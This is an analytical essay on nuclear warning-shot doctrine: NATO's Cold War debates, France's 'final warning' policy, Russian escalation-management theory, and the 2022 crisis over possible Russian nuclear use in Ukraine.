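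In 1974 the ministers also began to study how NATO should tell an enemy what it was doing. According to Michaels, a message sent before the allies had decided to fire would be an ultimatum, to which the enemy might yield. A message sent after they had decided, but before the weapons exploded, would explain that the strike was limited. Either one would give the enemy time to strike first. A public message might show that NATO was acting as a last resort, but it could provoke widespread opposition and make it harder for Moscow to back down gracefully. Some officials preferred a private message by hotline. The supreme commander insisted that no general notice should reveal how NATO would use the weapons. Nearly ten years later, a review of the 1983 exercise found that the alliance still had no formal procedure.

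Exercises also exposed timing problems. In 1975 messages took so long to reach capitals that a commander would send a "Whiskey" message, warning that he might request nuclear weapons, before the "Romeo" message requesting them. A participant in a 1968 exercise had seen staff officers trying to make the situation sound desperate enough for their leaders to agree. Governments would probably have struggled to judge from such a message whether a small demonstration would still be in time.

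The General Political Guidelines of October 1986 finally covered both initial and follow-on use. They leaned towards the European view that nuclear weapons should send a political signal, rather than the American military's preference for using them in large numbers to fight. They also set out consultation procedures. By most accounts they shifted attention towards targets on the attacker's own territory, including the Soviet Union, whereas BERCON BRAVO had envisaged a burst in empty sky.

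### Where the weapons would fall

Geography explains much of this dispute. Rogers told Nixon that a weapon for use on a European battlefield was "tactical" to Americans and "strategic" to Europeans. American officials wanted strong conventional forces, a late decision on nuclear use, and a war that stayed limited if deterrence failed. Kamp (2025) writes in *Basics of a New Nuclear Strategy for NATO* that they preferred targets in Europe and tried to avoid Soviet territory for as long as possible, because a strike there might provoke retaliation against the United States.

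European governments feared that the superpowers would fight on European soil and emerge largely unharmed. They wanted to threaten early nuclear use so that Moscow would have to consider the American strategic arsenal before it attacked. West Germany had the most at stake, because either a long conventional defence or nuclear strikes on Soviet divisions inside its territory would wreck the country. Bonn therefore wanted any nuclear use to be decided quickly, involve few weapons and hit targets farther east. It also recognized that giving several governments a veto over nuclear use would make deterrence less credible, so it sought influence in Washington more than a collective vote at NATO.

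Britain broadly shared the continental view and argued for it more bluntly, partly because it wanted to save money on conventional forces. British leaders also had a separate agreement with Washington on joint decisions about American nuclear weapons based in Britain, which gave them more say than most allies had.

### The case for the shot

A nuclear warning shot fired early might stop a war before the fighting destroyed what NATO was defending. NATO could fire it at sea or over a military site in Eastern Europe before its front broke, and so avoid setting off dozens of weapons among West German towns. A planner who expected NATO to lose the conventional battle had to weigh the danger of firing it against the danger of surrendering or of using far more nuclear weapons later.

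The shot would also leave Moscow to decide whether to start a general war. An American president might not want to begin one over Hamburg, but once he had used a single weapon, Soviet leaders could no longer assume the fighting would stay conventional. They would have to stop or take the next step themselves. *Escalation and the Nuclear Option*, Brodie's mid-1960s RAND study, gave reasons to think they would stop. Moscow had been reluctant to push too hard over Berlin in 1948, 1958 and 1961, and it had backed down quickly over Cuba when Washington stood firm. Brodie concluded that Soviet leaders feared general war as much as American leaders did.

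This evidence is useful but limited, because no one had exploded a nuclear weapon in any of those crises, and Khrushchev could withdraw from Cuba without first suffering a nuclear strike.

### The case against it

A harmless shot, like a wartime test, could suggest reluctance. Soviet commanders could well have taken it as evidence that NATO was divided and was doing the least its members could agree on. Aiming at a military target would reduce this risk but make the Soviets more likely to reply in kind.

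The shot would also give Soviet forces reason to spread out and to attack NATO's nuclear depots and airfields. NATO would lose the surprise that any later battlefield strike depended on. The Federation of American Scientists warned that even preparing the shot could bring a pre-emptive Soviet strike if Moscow overreacted. If the Soviet Union replied in kind, NATO would again have to decide what to do next. For example, if one bomb on an isolated airfield in Poland were answered with one on an isolated airfield in West Germany, NATO would be no nearer to stopping the invasion, and its members would be more frightened.

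A demonstration shot would not destroy bridges or stop tanks, so the front would keep collapsing while diplomats tried to interpret the explosion. A Soviet commander who expected to win within days therefore had good reason to keep going. Firing earlier would help, but governments were unlikely to agree to it because ministers wanted to be sure that conventional defence had failed. By then, a signal without military effect might be too late.

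Later evidence about Soviet planning strengthens this case. A 1964 Warsaw Pact war plan for the Czechoslovak front provided for 131 nuclear missiles and bombs, 41 of them for the first strike. The plan assumed a large-scale NATO nuclear attack, so it does not show how Moscow would have responded to a limited one. Soviet planners became more interested in conventional war over the following decades, and in 1982 Leonid Brezhnev promised not to use nuclear weapons first. But in February 1983 the KGB told its officers abroad to watch for NATO's nuclear consultations as a sign of a coming attack on the Soviet Union. The consultations that NATO hoped would keep its first strike limited could therefore have convinced Moscow that a much larger one was coming.

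On balance, the critics of a harmless shot had the better argument, since even most of its supporters had abandoned it by 1969. The case for a small strike on a real target is harder to dismiss because it depends on how much worse the alternatives would have been, though neither side could show that Moscow would stop.

### France's final warning

France started from the opposite position before it adopted the warning shot. In the 1960s its government did not distinguish between limited and major aggression, and planned to bombard the enemy's rear with strategic weapons at the outset. But nobody could be sure that a French president would risk the destruction of Paris because Soviet tanks had crossed a line in Germany. A warning strike would give him one step to take before he had to make that choice.

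France's first weapon for this task was Pluton, a short-range missile that entered service in 1974. It was unpopular in West Germany because it would probably have hit Soviet forces while they were still on West German territory. The West German government spent more than a decade asking to be consulted. François Mitterrand promised in February 1986 to consult it, but the two governments never worked out how. France has since given up its land-based missiles and would now have to use an aircraft or a submarine.

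France may carry out a single nuclear strike, which French officials call the final warning (*ultime avertissement*), to show an aggressor that the nature of the conflict has changed. In February 2020, President Emmanuel Macron said France would not repeat the strike, and the policy was still national doctrine in 2026. If the aggressor continued, France would then inflict damage the aggressor could not accept, above all on its centres of power.

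Ruling out a second warning spares France the problem of follow-on use that occupied NATO for 17 years. It also makes the shot look less like hesitation, because France has said in advance what would come next. However, the warning then depends entirely on the threat of a strategic attack, which Russia could answer by destroying France. An opponent that doubted this threat before the warning might still doubt it afterwards. France can at least decide quickly, because its government does not have to persuade a council of allies.

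### Kamp's case for reopening the debate

NATO let its rules lapse after the Cold War. In 1999 it announced that it had ended its standing peacetime nuclear plans, and Kamp, a German security analyst, argues that it has had no agreed nuclear strategy since. NATO's 2012 deterrence review did not cover the purpose of nuclear use, the conditions for it or how the allies would consult. Kamp thinks the 2023 decision to modernize NATO's nuclear forces dealt mainly with military planning and left the political questions open.

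Kamp would keep the option of using nuclear weapons first, but without the old pressure to use them early. He judges that NATO's conventional forces are now stronger than Russia's, so if Russia seized a limited area of Estonia or Latvia, NATO could retake it, cut off Russian supplies or occupy Russian land. NATO would therefore have time to consult, and would probably consider using nuclear weapons only if Russia had used them against the alliance or was about to. He also wants political leaders to rehearse these decisions again, since NATO's current nuclear exercise, Steadfast Noon, covers only technical work such as handling bombs and loading aircraft.

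Kamp considers the main dispute over the warning shot settled. NATO would use nuclear weapons to persuade an attacker to stop, but would not detonate them over uninhabited land, because Russia could mistake that for a lack of determination. The strike would have to do damage, and he would aim it mainly at Russian territory, with some possible targets in Belarus.

This avoids the weakness of BERCON BRAVO, but the American estimate of 1961 also held that Moscow would feel compelled to answer even one strike on an isolated site on its own soil. Kamp does not explain why Russia would now behave differently. His argument about conventional forces also reverses the roles of the Cold War, when NATO planned to use nuclear weapons first because it expected to lose without them. If he is right about the present balance, Russia now has more reason to consider first use, and he does not rule out Russian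 nuclear strikes on the ports and transport hubs through which American reinforcements would arrive.

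## 1993 to 2021: whether Russia planned to escalate in order to end a war

After the Soviet Union broke up, Russia faced an opponent with stronger conventional forces, as NATO had for forty years, and it turned to a similar remedy. In 1993 it dropped Brezhnev's promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and over the next decade its officers worked out how a few nuclear strikes might end a war that Russia was losing. Many American officials later believed this had become a plan, which they called "escalate to de-escalate".

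"Escalate to de-escalate" is an American phrase. Ryan (2020), in *Is 'Escalate to Deescalate' Part of Russia's Nuclear Toolbox?*, traces its first official use to testimony that Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, and Admiral James Winnefeld gave to Congress in June 2015. They meant a strategy of ending a conventional war through coercive threats, including limited nuclear use, and they warned that anyone who expected to control escalation in this way was playing with fire. Russian officers use only the term "de-escalation", by which they mean making the enemy stop.

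### A weak army and a borrowed idea

Soviet commanders relied on the threat of massive retaliation and thought little about how deterrence works. According to Minic (2025), in *Russia’s Nuclear Deterrence Put to the Test by the War in Ukraine*, their successors began to study the subject because Russia was poor and its army weak, because they thought Western precision weapons could decide a war, and because they were reading Western strategy. Within a few years they had absorbed American strategic writing from the Cold War, which their teachers had regarded as heresy.

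Russia's 1993 military doctrine no longer ruled out first use of nuclear weapons, but it also declared that even limited use could grow into a massive exchange. The doctrine disappointed many officers, who complained that this warning cast doubt on the leadership's will to use nuclear weapons at all.

In March 1999 NATO began bombing Yugoslavia over Kosovo without the approval of the UN Security Council, and some Russians saw a parallel with their own war in Chechnya. Boris Yeltsin ordered the development of new tactical nuclear missiles. Minic thinks Kosovo mattered less than Western commentators have often suggested by dating Russia's change of strategy to this moment. Russian officers had argued for limited nuclear first use since 1993, and in 1997 two analysts at the General Staff's research centre had published a sequence of steps that began with nuclear demonstrations.

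That June, Russia held the Zapad-99 exercise. In the scenario described in Elhefnawy's *De-escalation*, NATO attacked Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, and Russia's conventional forces could not hold it. Bombers then fired nuclear cruise missiles at targets in Poland and the United States. The defence minister, Igor Sergeyev, confirmed the simulated nuclear strikes and said they showed Russia was willing to use nuclear weapons once all other means had run out.

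### The article of 1999

The best-known Russian text on the subject appeared in the same months, in the defence ministry's journal *Military Thought*. Major General Viktor Levshin and two colonels, A. V. Nedelin and M. E. Sosnovsky, argued that nuclear weapons could serve to de-escalate a war as well as to win one. They proposed six levels of use:

1. **Demonstration:** single strikes on deserted land or water, or on minor military targets with few or no people.
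2. **Intimidation and demonstration:** single strikes on transport hubs and similar structures to confine the fighting, or on parts of the invading force to disrupt its command.
3. **Intimidation:** several strikes on the main enemy force in one sector, to change the balance there.
4. **Intimidation and retaliation:** concentrated strikes on enemy forces in one or more neighbouring sectors.
5. **Retaliation and intimidation:** a mass strike on the attacker's forces throughout the theatre of operations.
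6. **Retaliation:** mass strikes across the whole theatre of war, possibly including economic targets, and coordinated with the strategic forces.

Only the lowest level is a demonstration strike in the strict sense, and even that could hit a manned target. From the third level upwards, the strikes are meant to affect the battle as much as the enemy's decisions. The coercion depends on combining small, frightening uses of short-range weapons with visible readiness to fire strategic ones, which would give the enemy the strongest reason to stop. This reasoning follows Schelling's argument about harm held in reserve and owes much to NATO's flexible response.

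Other officers disagreed, mostly about timing. In *Russian Strategy for Escalation Management*, Fink and Kofman (2020) follow the dispute through nine articles published between 1997 and 2002. S. V. Kreydin, of a defence ministry institute, wanted to use nuclear weapons early, partly because a long conventional phase would give NATO time to destroy Russia's nuclear forces. Analysts at the General Staff's centre replied that nuclear use had to be a last resort. Three air-defence researchers thought that both sides underestimated the practical difficulties, and would have preferred to spend the money on conventional forces.

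The theorists also had to explain why NATO would stop rather than retaliate. Most assumed that Western societies were more sensitive to losses than Russia was. A few called this assumption dangerous, particularly if Russia waited to use nuclear weapons until its army had already been beaten. Some writers considered what the enemy would need in order to yield. Their principles for nuclear deterrence included an ultimatum, a way to de-escalate, and a defeat that let the enemy save face.

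The government adopted part of this thinking. Its 2000 doctrine allowed nuclear use against large-scale conventional aggression in situations critical to national security, wording that General Vladimir Dvorkin, the head of a missile research institute, had proposed two years earlier. In October 2003 the defence ministry published a paper on the tasks of the armed forces that officially defined "de-escalation of aggression" as "forcing the enemy to halt military action" by threatening or carrying out strikes of varying intensity, with conventional weapons, nuclear weapons or both. Minic finds that the term has never appeared in another doctrinal document.

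### Three readings

The Pentagon adopted the most alarming interpretation in its *Nuclear Posture Review* of February 2018. The review said that Russia "threatens and exercises limited nuclear first use", and that Moscow seemed to expect, mistakenly, that such threats or strikes could paralyse NATO and end a war on Russian terms. Supporters of this view feared that Russia would seize part of a Baltic state before NATO could react, then fire a nuclear weapon, or threaten to, so that the alliance would let it keep the territory. They pointed to Russia's large stock of non-strategic nuclear weapons, and after the annexation of Crimea in 2014 they no longer trusted its declared restraint. One of them, David Johnson, argued that any Russian statement implying a high nuclear threshold should be treated as deception.

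Olga Oliker and Andrey Baklitskiy argued in 2018 that Washington was solving a problem that did not exist. The Norwegian scholar Kristin Ven Bruusgaard makes the fuller case in *Myths and misconceptions around Russian military intent* (Lanoszka, Stoicescu and colleagues, 2022). She argues that Russia threatens first use chiefly to deter a large or regional war that would endanger the state. In her account, early use was part of Russian thinking in the late 1990s, but Russia moved away from it as its conventional forces improved. She says Western analysts changed their view of Russia's foreign policy after 2014 and then reinterpreted its nuclear strategy to match, inferring its intentions from the capabilities of its weapons. She still thinks Russia might well use nuclear weapons if it were losing a war with NATO, and she considers this a harder problem than nuclear blackmail over a Baltic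 town.

Kofman, Fink and Edmonds (2020), researchers at CNA, an American institute that works largely for the navy, tried to settle the matter by reading more than 700 Russian military articles. *Russian Strategy for Escalation Management* describes a system that runs from peacetime to nuclear war and combines diplomatic pressure, conventional strikes and nuclear threats. At each stage Russia would inflict a measured "dose" of damage, large enough to outweigh what the enemy hoped to gain, and wait for the response. It would begin by moving forces and raising their readiness, then carry out single and later grouped conventional strikes on targets such as power stations. It would resort to a nuclear demonstration only as a regional war grew, at about the same stage as single nuclear strikes on enemy troops or on a target in a third country.

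In a shorter article, *Escalation Management and Nuclear Employment in Russian Military Strategy*, Kofman and Fink (2020) conclude that both of the other camps are partly wrong. Russia has a strategy for limited nuclear use, but it is not a single move made early. The conventional strikes also help make the nuclear threat believable, because an enemy that has just lost its power stations can more easily imagine what might follow.

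### Declared doctrine

The conditions under which Moscow said it might use nuclear weapons first, against an enemy that had used only conventional ones, changed several times.

| Year | Document | Declared condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Military doctrine | First use no longer excluded, with a warning that limited use could escalate |
| 1997 | National security concept | Armed aggression that threatens Russia's existence as a sovereign state |
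| 2000 | Military doctrine | Large-scale aggression in situations critical to national security |
| 2010 and 2014 | Military doctrines | Aggression that puts the very existence of the state in jeopardy |
| 2020 | Policy on nuclear deterrence | As in 2010, or an attack on sites that Russia needs for nuclear retaliation |

The return to a higher threshold for nuclear use in 2010 is the best evidence for Ven Bruusgaard's view. Oliker and Baklitskiy add that a government that wants to frighten its enemies with small nuclear strikes has to let them know beforehand that it might carry them out, as NATO did in the Cold War. They argue that a government undercuts this threat if it insists that it would use nuclear weapons only when the survival of the state is at stake.

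It is less clear that better conventional forces explain the change. In *The Evolution of Russian Nuclear Doctrine*, a study for the British institute RUSI, Kaushal and Dolzikova (2025) point out that in 2010 the Russian army had just performed poorly against Georgia and had barely begun to modernize.

Published doctrine does not rule out a secret plan either. Ryan notes that Russians use "doctrine" to mean policy guidance, which does not cover methods of fighting. In 2010 the government also approved a separate, secret document on nuclear deterrence. A few months earlier, Nikolai Patrushev, the secretary of the Security Council, had told a newspaper that the new doctrine would allow preventive nuclear strikes in critical situations, but the published text did not include that provision.

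Vladimir Putin said in October 2018 that Russia's nuclear concept included no pre-emptive strike. But Kofman and Fink observe that such statements concern strategic forces and avoid mentioning shorter-range weapons. A nuclear warning shot during a conventional war would not be pre-emptive in any case. In its first full public statement of nuclear policy, in 2020, Russia said that the purpose of nuclear deterrence during a war was to prevent escalation and end the fighting on acceptable terms. Supporters of the Pentagon's view could cite that sentence, though most nuclear powers would say something similar. American doctrine of 2019 also lists escalating a conflict "to sue for peace on more favorable terms" among the possible reasons for nuclear use.

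A naval policy that Putin approved in July 2017 comes closer to the idea of escalating to end a war. It states that, while a conflict is escalating, showing readiness and determination to use non-strategic nuclear weapons is an effective deterrent. This undermines the claim that Moscow had lost interest in using such weapons to apply pressure, but it does not prove that Russia planned demonstration strikes, because a government can show readiness by moving warheads without exploding one. The policy also made destroying an enemy fleet with nuclear weapons one of the navy's main tasks, which is ordinary warfighting.

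### Journals, exercises and weapons

Military journals can show which ideas officers took seriously and occasionally, as with Dvorkin's wording, which ones the government adopted, but not what a president would order, as Kofman and colleagues acknowledge. The journals also contain many rejected proposals. In 2015, for example, two colonels were still demanding that Russia threaten pre-emptive nuclear use, and lamented that the 2014 doctrine had rejected the idea.

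Minic finds that most Russian theorists between 1993 and 2003 wanted to use nuclear weapons at the start of a war. Fink and Kofman, who cover the whole period to 2020, find that supporters of early use lost the debate in Russian military thought. The two findings are compatible if early use lost support as Russia acquired long-range conventional missiles, which could frighten an opponent in the first days of a war at much less risk.

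The exercises also suggest that Russia would use nuclear weapons late in a war. Dmitry Adamsky, an Israeli scholar of Russian strategy, found that in those held between 2004 and 2010, Russian forces crossed the nuclear threshold in the last phase, when a superior enemy was winning. However, Russian commanders have confirmed simulated nuclear strikes only for Zapad-99. Western analysts had to judge from the units and missiles involved whether later exercises included them. Even in Zapad-99, the purpose of the strikes was uncertain. A journalist reported Sergeyev as saying that they had enabled the army to break through, which sounds more like an attempt to win a battle than to stop a war. Exercises can show that forces practise nuclear strikes, but not how their leaders expect the enemy to respond.

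Russia cut its stock of non-strategic nuclear weapons by about three quarters after the Cold War, but kept far more of them than the United States and has since modernized them. In the late 1990s it also worked on lower-yield warheads, with Putin's support before he became president. The CIA thought that Moscow wanted weapons it could use on its own soil without killing many civilians. A demonstration strike needs only one warhead, so the size of the stockpile fits better with plans to sink ships and destroy airfields in a large war, although any of those weapons could also serve as a warning.

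### The leaked files

Leaked planning and training papers are closer to what the armed forces intended. In 2024 the Financial Times reported on 29 secret Russian files from 2008 to 2014, which included war-game scenarios and presentations for naval officers. Their triggers for nuclear use were lower than "the very existence of the state" suggests, and included an enemy landing on Russian territory and the loss of a fifth of Russia's ballistic-missile submarines. The Kremlin's spokesman said he doubted that the papers were genuine.

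According to the newspaper's second report, published in August 2024, the files also provided for a demonstration strike in a remote area. Russia might carry it out under an immediate threat of aggression, before any fighting began, to show that it had such weapons ready and intended to use them.

If the files are genuine, Russian officers were being taught about demonstration strikes some years after the theorists' debate ended, and it is hard to argue that the idea was only a Western invention. But the files do not fully support any of the three readings. The strike comes earlier than in CNA's sequence, and its purpose of preventing an attack on Russia fits Ven Bruusgaard's account better than the Pentagon's. Officers also train for many things their governments never approve, and these files are training material more than ten years old, from before Russia had built up its conventional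 missile force.

On this evidence, CNA's description is the most accurate, except that a demonstration need not come late. The Pentagon was right that coercive nuclear use was one of Russia's options, but it had little evidence that Moscow was confident it would work. The distinction between protecting Russia and keeping its conquests is also less clear than it seems, because Russia can annex land and then apply a defensive doctrine to it.

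### The low-yield Trident warhead

The main American response was the W76-2, a version of the standard Trident submarine warhead with its yield reduced to about five kilotons, roughly a third of the Hiroshima bomb's. The Pentagon called for it in the 2018 review, and the navy had it at sea by early 2020.

The case for a low-yield submarine warhead concerns how a US president could respond to a single small Russian nuclear strike. The United States already had low-yield weapons, but aircraft had to deliver them, and Russian air defences might shoot the aircraft down. Its submarine warheads were reliable but had yields of around 100 kilotons or more. If Moscow believed that the president would be unwilling to use either, it might think it could fire a nuclear warning shot without retaliation. A small warhead on a missile that was almost certain to get through would remove that expectation,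 and Washington would not need an ally's permission to base it.

Ven Bruusgaard argues that if Russia would use nuclear weapons mainly to avoid a disastrous defeat, the warhead would not change its calculation much by giving the United States another option for a limited exchange, and that Western governments would do better to plan how to end a war before Russia became desperate. Kofman and colleagues give another reason to doubt the warhead's value. American strategists often want to answer a strike in kind, whereas Russian concepts of escalation do not depend on matching the yield of the other side's weapons. Moscow might therefore not recognize a five-kiloton reply as an attempt at moderation.

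The more serious objection to the low-yield W76-2 warhead is that the same submarines launch the same missiles with larger warheads, so Russian radar operators could not tell a limited reply from the start of an attack on their nuclear forces. Kaushal and Dolzikova accept this but argue that the confusion may strengthen deterrence. In its 2020 policy, Russia listed reliable warning of ballistic missiles launched at its territory among the conditions for nuclear use, without distinguishing between kinds of warhead. They think this was a sensible answer to the W76-2 but also made a Russian warning shot riskier. If Russia fired one small weapon and the United States replied with another, Moscow would by its own declaration be close to a general nuclear war.

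### The argument in 2025

Kaushal and Dolzikova think that Russia's scope for limited nuclear use had begun to shrink before the invasion of Ukraine. A state can risk a small nuclear strike only if it is sure that enough of its arsenal would survive the reply. If it fears a disarming attack, firing one weapon gives the enemy a reason and an opportunity to attempt one. From about 2017 Russian officers wrote more and more about an American disarming attack, which would combine precise conventional missiles, more accurate submarine warheads and missile defence. Moscow's new weapons, such as the Poseidon nuclear torpedo, seem meant to preserve its ability to retaliate after such an attack. Kaushal and Dolzikova consider the Russian fear exaggerated and the trend reversible. Some of their evidence has other explanations.

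Better missile defences and long-range weapons in Europe would make a nuclear warning less attractive to Russia before a war, but could make escalation harder to stop once a war had begun.

Minic thinks that Russia probably never developed a clear and stable concept of limited strikes, whereas CNA found a reasonably mature system. He attributes this to culture and bureaucracy as well as theory, although he accepts that such strikes became part of Russian strategy. Officers never agreed on when to fire, and they continued to doubt whether their command systems could manage a controlled series of nuclear strikes. If he is right, a Russian president who asked for a demonstration strike would have received several incompatible proposals. Minic also expected that the war in Ukraine might lead Moscow to lower its declared threshold for nuclear use again, which it did in November 2024.

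## 2022 to 2026: Russian nuclear threats over Ukraine

In the autumn of 2022 Russia was losing a conventional campaign, the situation for which its theorists had proposed small nuclear strikes. For several weeks American officials thought Russia might carry one out, but it never did. The public evidence about why is thin because it consists mostly of speeches, leaks and what American officials later told journalists.

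### From Kharkiv to Kherson

Ukraine attacked in the Kharkiv region in early September and retook thousands of square kilometres within days. On 21 September Vladimir Putin announced he would call up 300,000 reservists. In the same speech he said Russia would use "all weapon systems available to us" against a threat to its territorial integrity, and added that this was not a bluff. Talmadge (2022), in *Why Russia’s mobilization may lower the risk of nuclear war*, noted that reservists are conventional forces and that a truly desperate Putin might have turned to non-strategic nuclear weapons instead.

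On 30 September Putin annexed four Ukrainian regions, none of which his army fully controlled. *Competition in Risk Taking* (2022) points out that this recast the war as a defence of Russian territory, and Western aid as aggression against Russia. Ukrainian troops kept advancing in the annexed regions. When they took the town of Lyman on 1 October, the Chechen leader Ramzan Kadyrov publicly called for a low-yield nuclear strike. Five days later Joe Biden told donors in New York that the world had not faced the prospect of Armageddon since the Cuban missile crisis.

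Russia's most exposed troops were at Kherson, on the west bank of the Dnipro, where Ukrainian rockets had wrecked the crossings behind them. Admiral Rob Bauer, who then chaired NATO's military committee, puts their number at about 20,000 in Euromaidan Press' *US warned Russia it would “be very, very sorry”* (2026). Other estimates are 30,000. If Ukraine cut them off, Russia would lose the troops and the only regional capital it had captured since the invasion.

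Meanwhile, American intelligence was listening to senior Russian officers discuss when and how they might use a tactical nuclear weapon. 112.ua's *Russia prepared to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine in 2022*, which relays a New York Times report, identifies one of them as General Sergei Surovikin, who took command of the Russian forces in Ukraine in October 2022. He reportedly talked about using such weapons on the battlefield to stop the Ukrainians from crossing the Dnipro and advancing on Crimea, which would have been a much greater escalation than a demonstration strike.

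On 21 October Lloyd Austin, the American defence secretary, telephoned his Russian counterpart, Sergei Shoigu. National Security Desk's newsletter *We know you are contemplating the use of tactical nuclear weapons* (2026) reports that Austin said there was "no scale of nuclear weapons use that we could overlook", and that after any use Washington would reconsider all the restraints it had observed in Ukraine. Shoigu objected to the threat, and Austin replied that he did not make threats.

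Two days later Shoigu called Austin and three other NATO defence ministers to claim that Ukraine was preparing a "dirty bomb", an ordinary explosive packed with radioactive material, and would blame Moscow for it. Western governments rejected the claim within hours. According to *Putin's Doomsday Scenario*, the Pentagon worried that the story could prepare the way for Russian nuclear use. Bauer recalls Russian calls to Paris, London and Washington about using nuclear weapons and dates them to September. He may mean these October calls, though there could have been earlier, undisclosed ones.

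Russia's partners India and China also urged restraint. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, told Putin in September that this was not an era of war, and in late October his defence minister told Shoigu that neither side should use nuclear weapons. On 27 October Putin told the Valdai Discussion Club, an annual conference of foreign-policy experts, that a nuclear strike in Ukraine would make no political or military sense. He also claimed there, in remarks quoted by Perkovich, that Russia had only hinted at nuclear use in response to Western statements. China's president, Xi Jinping, publicly opposed the use or threat of nuclear weapons in early November.

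On 9 November Russia announced that it would leave the west bank, and its troops crossed the river over the next few nights. On 14 November William Burns, the director of the CIA, met the head of Russian foreign intelligence in Ankara and warned him against using nuclear weapons. The G20 leaders' declaration in Bali on 16 November, which Russia accepted, called the use or threat of nuclear weapons "inadmissible".

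### The 50 per cent estimate

The best-known estimate of the risk of nuclear use during the crisis comes from the journalist Bob Woodward's book *War*, published in October 2024. According to ABC News' *US scrambled to urge Putin not to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine*, American intelligence pointed to a 50 per cent chance that Putin would use tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces surrounded 30,000 Russian troops at Kherson. Woodward writes in *Excerpts From 'War'* that the estimate had previously been about 5 per cent and then 10.

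Many retellings leave out the condition. *US Thought Risk of Russia Using a Nuclear Weapon Was at 50%*, for example, opens with a flat 50 per cent chance and mentions the encirclement only later. The difference is large. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of an encirclement was 20 per cent, and that the chance of nuclear use without one was 5 per cent. The overall chance was then

(0.2 × 0.5) + (0.8 × 0.05) = 0.14,

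or about one in seven. If an encirclement was only 10 per cent likely, the overall chance falls to just under 10 per cent. These would still be alarming odds for the first nuclear attack since 1945, but they are far from a coin flip.

Accounts also disagree about the estimate's conditions, size and date. Perkovich puts it at "up to" 50 per cent if Russian lines failed dramatically and Russia's control of Crimea was in doubt. In 112.ua's version, the condition was a collapse of the Russian defences, and the estimate rose after the Surovikin intercept in October. Woodward dates the estimate to late September. A summary of Kühn's work quotes "fifty percent or higher". Different agencies may have made several assessments, or sources may have remembered a single one differently.

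These versions come from Woodward's interviews and from officials whom reporters mostly did not name, not from published intelligence documents. Burns did say publicly in 2024 that he thought there had been a "genuine risk". Boing Boing's *U.S. planned rigorously for Russia using nukes on battlefield in Ukraine* (2024) reports that two senior officials told CNN the fear was based on several developments as well as new intelligence.

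Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, often saw "false precision" in such figures but felt he could not dismiss this one, according to Outlook's *All the President's Men* (2025). National Security Desk reports that American officials disagreed about whether the intercepted officers were expressing an intention or doing routine contingency work. The leaks also showed that Putin was not part of the conversations.

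Anyone who overheard the Joint Chiefs planning for Quemoy in 1958 would have had similar grounds for alarm, but Eisenhower had reserved for himself the decision to use nuclear weapons. Such discussions among military staff justify concern, but they are weak evidence of what will happen.

Russia's restraint also doesn't show whether the Kherson estimate was right, because the estimate was about what Russia would do if Ukraine surrounded the Russian troops there, and Ukraine never did.

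### Why 135 statements are not 135 threats

Voice of America, the American state broadcaster, counted 135 Russian "nuclear threats" between 24 February 2022 and 17 December 2024. Perkovich thinks only one episode in that period was an urgent threat. Most of the rest were allusions to Russia's nuclear strength, or gestures that did not change the operational status of its forces. Counting statements gives a television remark by a former president the same weight as a warning from the sitting president, who can order a launch.

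He asks four questions about threatening words:

1. Did the leader who can order a launch say them, or endorse them?
2. Do they contain a clear demand?
3. Do the state's losses meet its own declared criteria for nuclear use?
4. Would the state have to act at once to relieve the danger or forestall an enemy's nuclear attack?

He would shade the answers from white through yellow to dark red, with grey for missing information, because few will be a plain yes or no.

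On 27 February 2022, three days after the invasion began, Putin put Russia's deterrent forces on what he called a special mode of combat duty. The Insider found no such mode in Russia's published regulations. The order scores low, and Perkovich classes it as an allusion accompanied by a gesture. France made its own gesture a few weeks later by sending two more nuclear-armed submarines to sea, so that three of its four were out at once. President Emmanuel Macron did not announce the move but meant the Russians to detect it.

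The episode of September and October 2022 scores much higher. Putin made the statement himself, his army was retreating, and the annexations meant that the fighting was now on land he called Russian. American officials said on almost every other occasion that they saw no preparations to use nuclear weapons, but they thought this threat was credible based on secret intelligence.

However, this classification depends partly on whether Russia made physical preparations, which the public evidence leaves unclear. In Perkovich's scheme, a credible expressed threat requires both an explicit demand and physical preparations. Putin's speech contained no precise demand, and Perkovich acknowledges that no details of any preparations are available. He filled in that part of his chart for illustration and has heard only vague hints of activity that might have involved non-strategic weapons.

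Other researchers reach compatible results. The German Institute for International and Security Affairs and the Peace Research Center Prague compiled a chronology of nuclear signals from autumn 2021 to January 2025. Peace Research Center Prague's *Our work has been featured in Ukraine* reports that Russia mostly tried to make escalation seem more likely and seldom made explicit coercive threats. CIDP's *Russian Brinkmanship, the War in Ukraine, and NATO Responses* finds that Russian signals were clearest and most frequent at the start of the war, when Russia wanted to keep NATO out, and in September and October 2022, when it wanted to hold the territory it had annexed.

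### Why Russia did not fire

The German scholar Ulrich Kühn has studied the crisis most closely. *The Fall Crisis of 2022* (Kühn 2025) reviews the main theories of why states refrain from using nuclear weapons, which are based on costs and benefits, moral norms or institutions. Kühn concludes that, without verifiable evidence, each theory can explain some of what happened. He thinks deterrence and the taboo against nuclear use stand out, and proposes a model that combines several causes. *What We Know And What We Don’t Know About The Fall Crisis* (Kühn 2026) sets out what is known, what is still disputed and which questions remain open.

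The speeches, the telephone calls and the retreat are well established. People still dispute whether the officers' talk reflected an intention and how much the American warnings mattered. Nobody outside a few governments knows what Putin meant to do or whether any Russian warhead left storage.

#### Little military value

Ukrainian troops advanced in dispersed groups, so one nuclear weapon would have destroyed few of them, and it would have exploded on land Russia had just annexed. Matthew Kroenig, writing for the Atlantic Council, feared that a nuclear strike could cripple the Ukrainian army, divide the West and force Kyiv to sue for peace. *Going Nuclear*, from Lawrence Freedman's newsletter, quotes this and questions what military or political problem a strike would have solved.

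This explains well enough why Russia did not use nuclear weapons to hold the front, but not why it fired no demonstration shot over the Black Sea, since a demonstration needs no massed target. One of the other explanations has to matter more in that case.

#### The threatened Western response

American officials publicly promised "catastrophic" consequences for nuclear use but kept the details private. Bauer heard second-hand that Washington had threatened to destroy the Russian forces in Ukraine with conventional weapons. Radosław Sikorski, the Polish foreign minister, said in May 2024 that the Americans had told Moscow they would hit all its positions in Ukraine even if a nuclear explosion killed nobody. If he was right, Russia could not have escaped punishment by choosing a harmless target, and the hope of escaping it is the main attraction of a demonstration strike.

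Allison concedes that what Sikorski described may have been a bluff. He argues that an American threat to attack would have been more credible than a NATO one because it did not require the allies to agree. Still, an attack would have put American and Russian forces at war, which Biden had tried hard to avoid, and Russia might have responded with more nuclear weapons. The Biden administration never threatened to use nuclear weapons itself. Perkovich notes that senior officials would not even say that all options were on the table.

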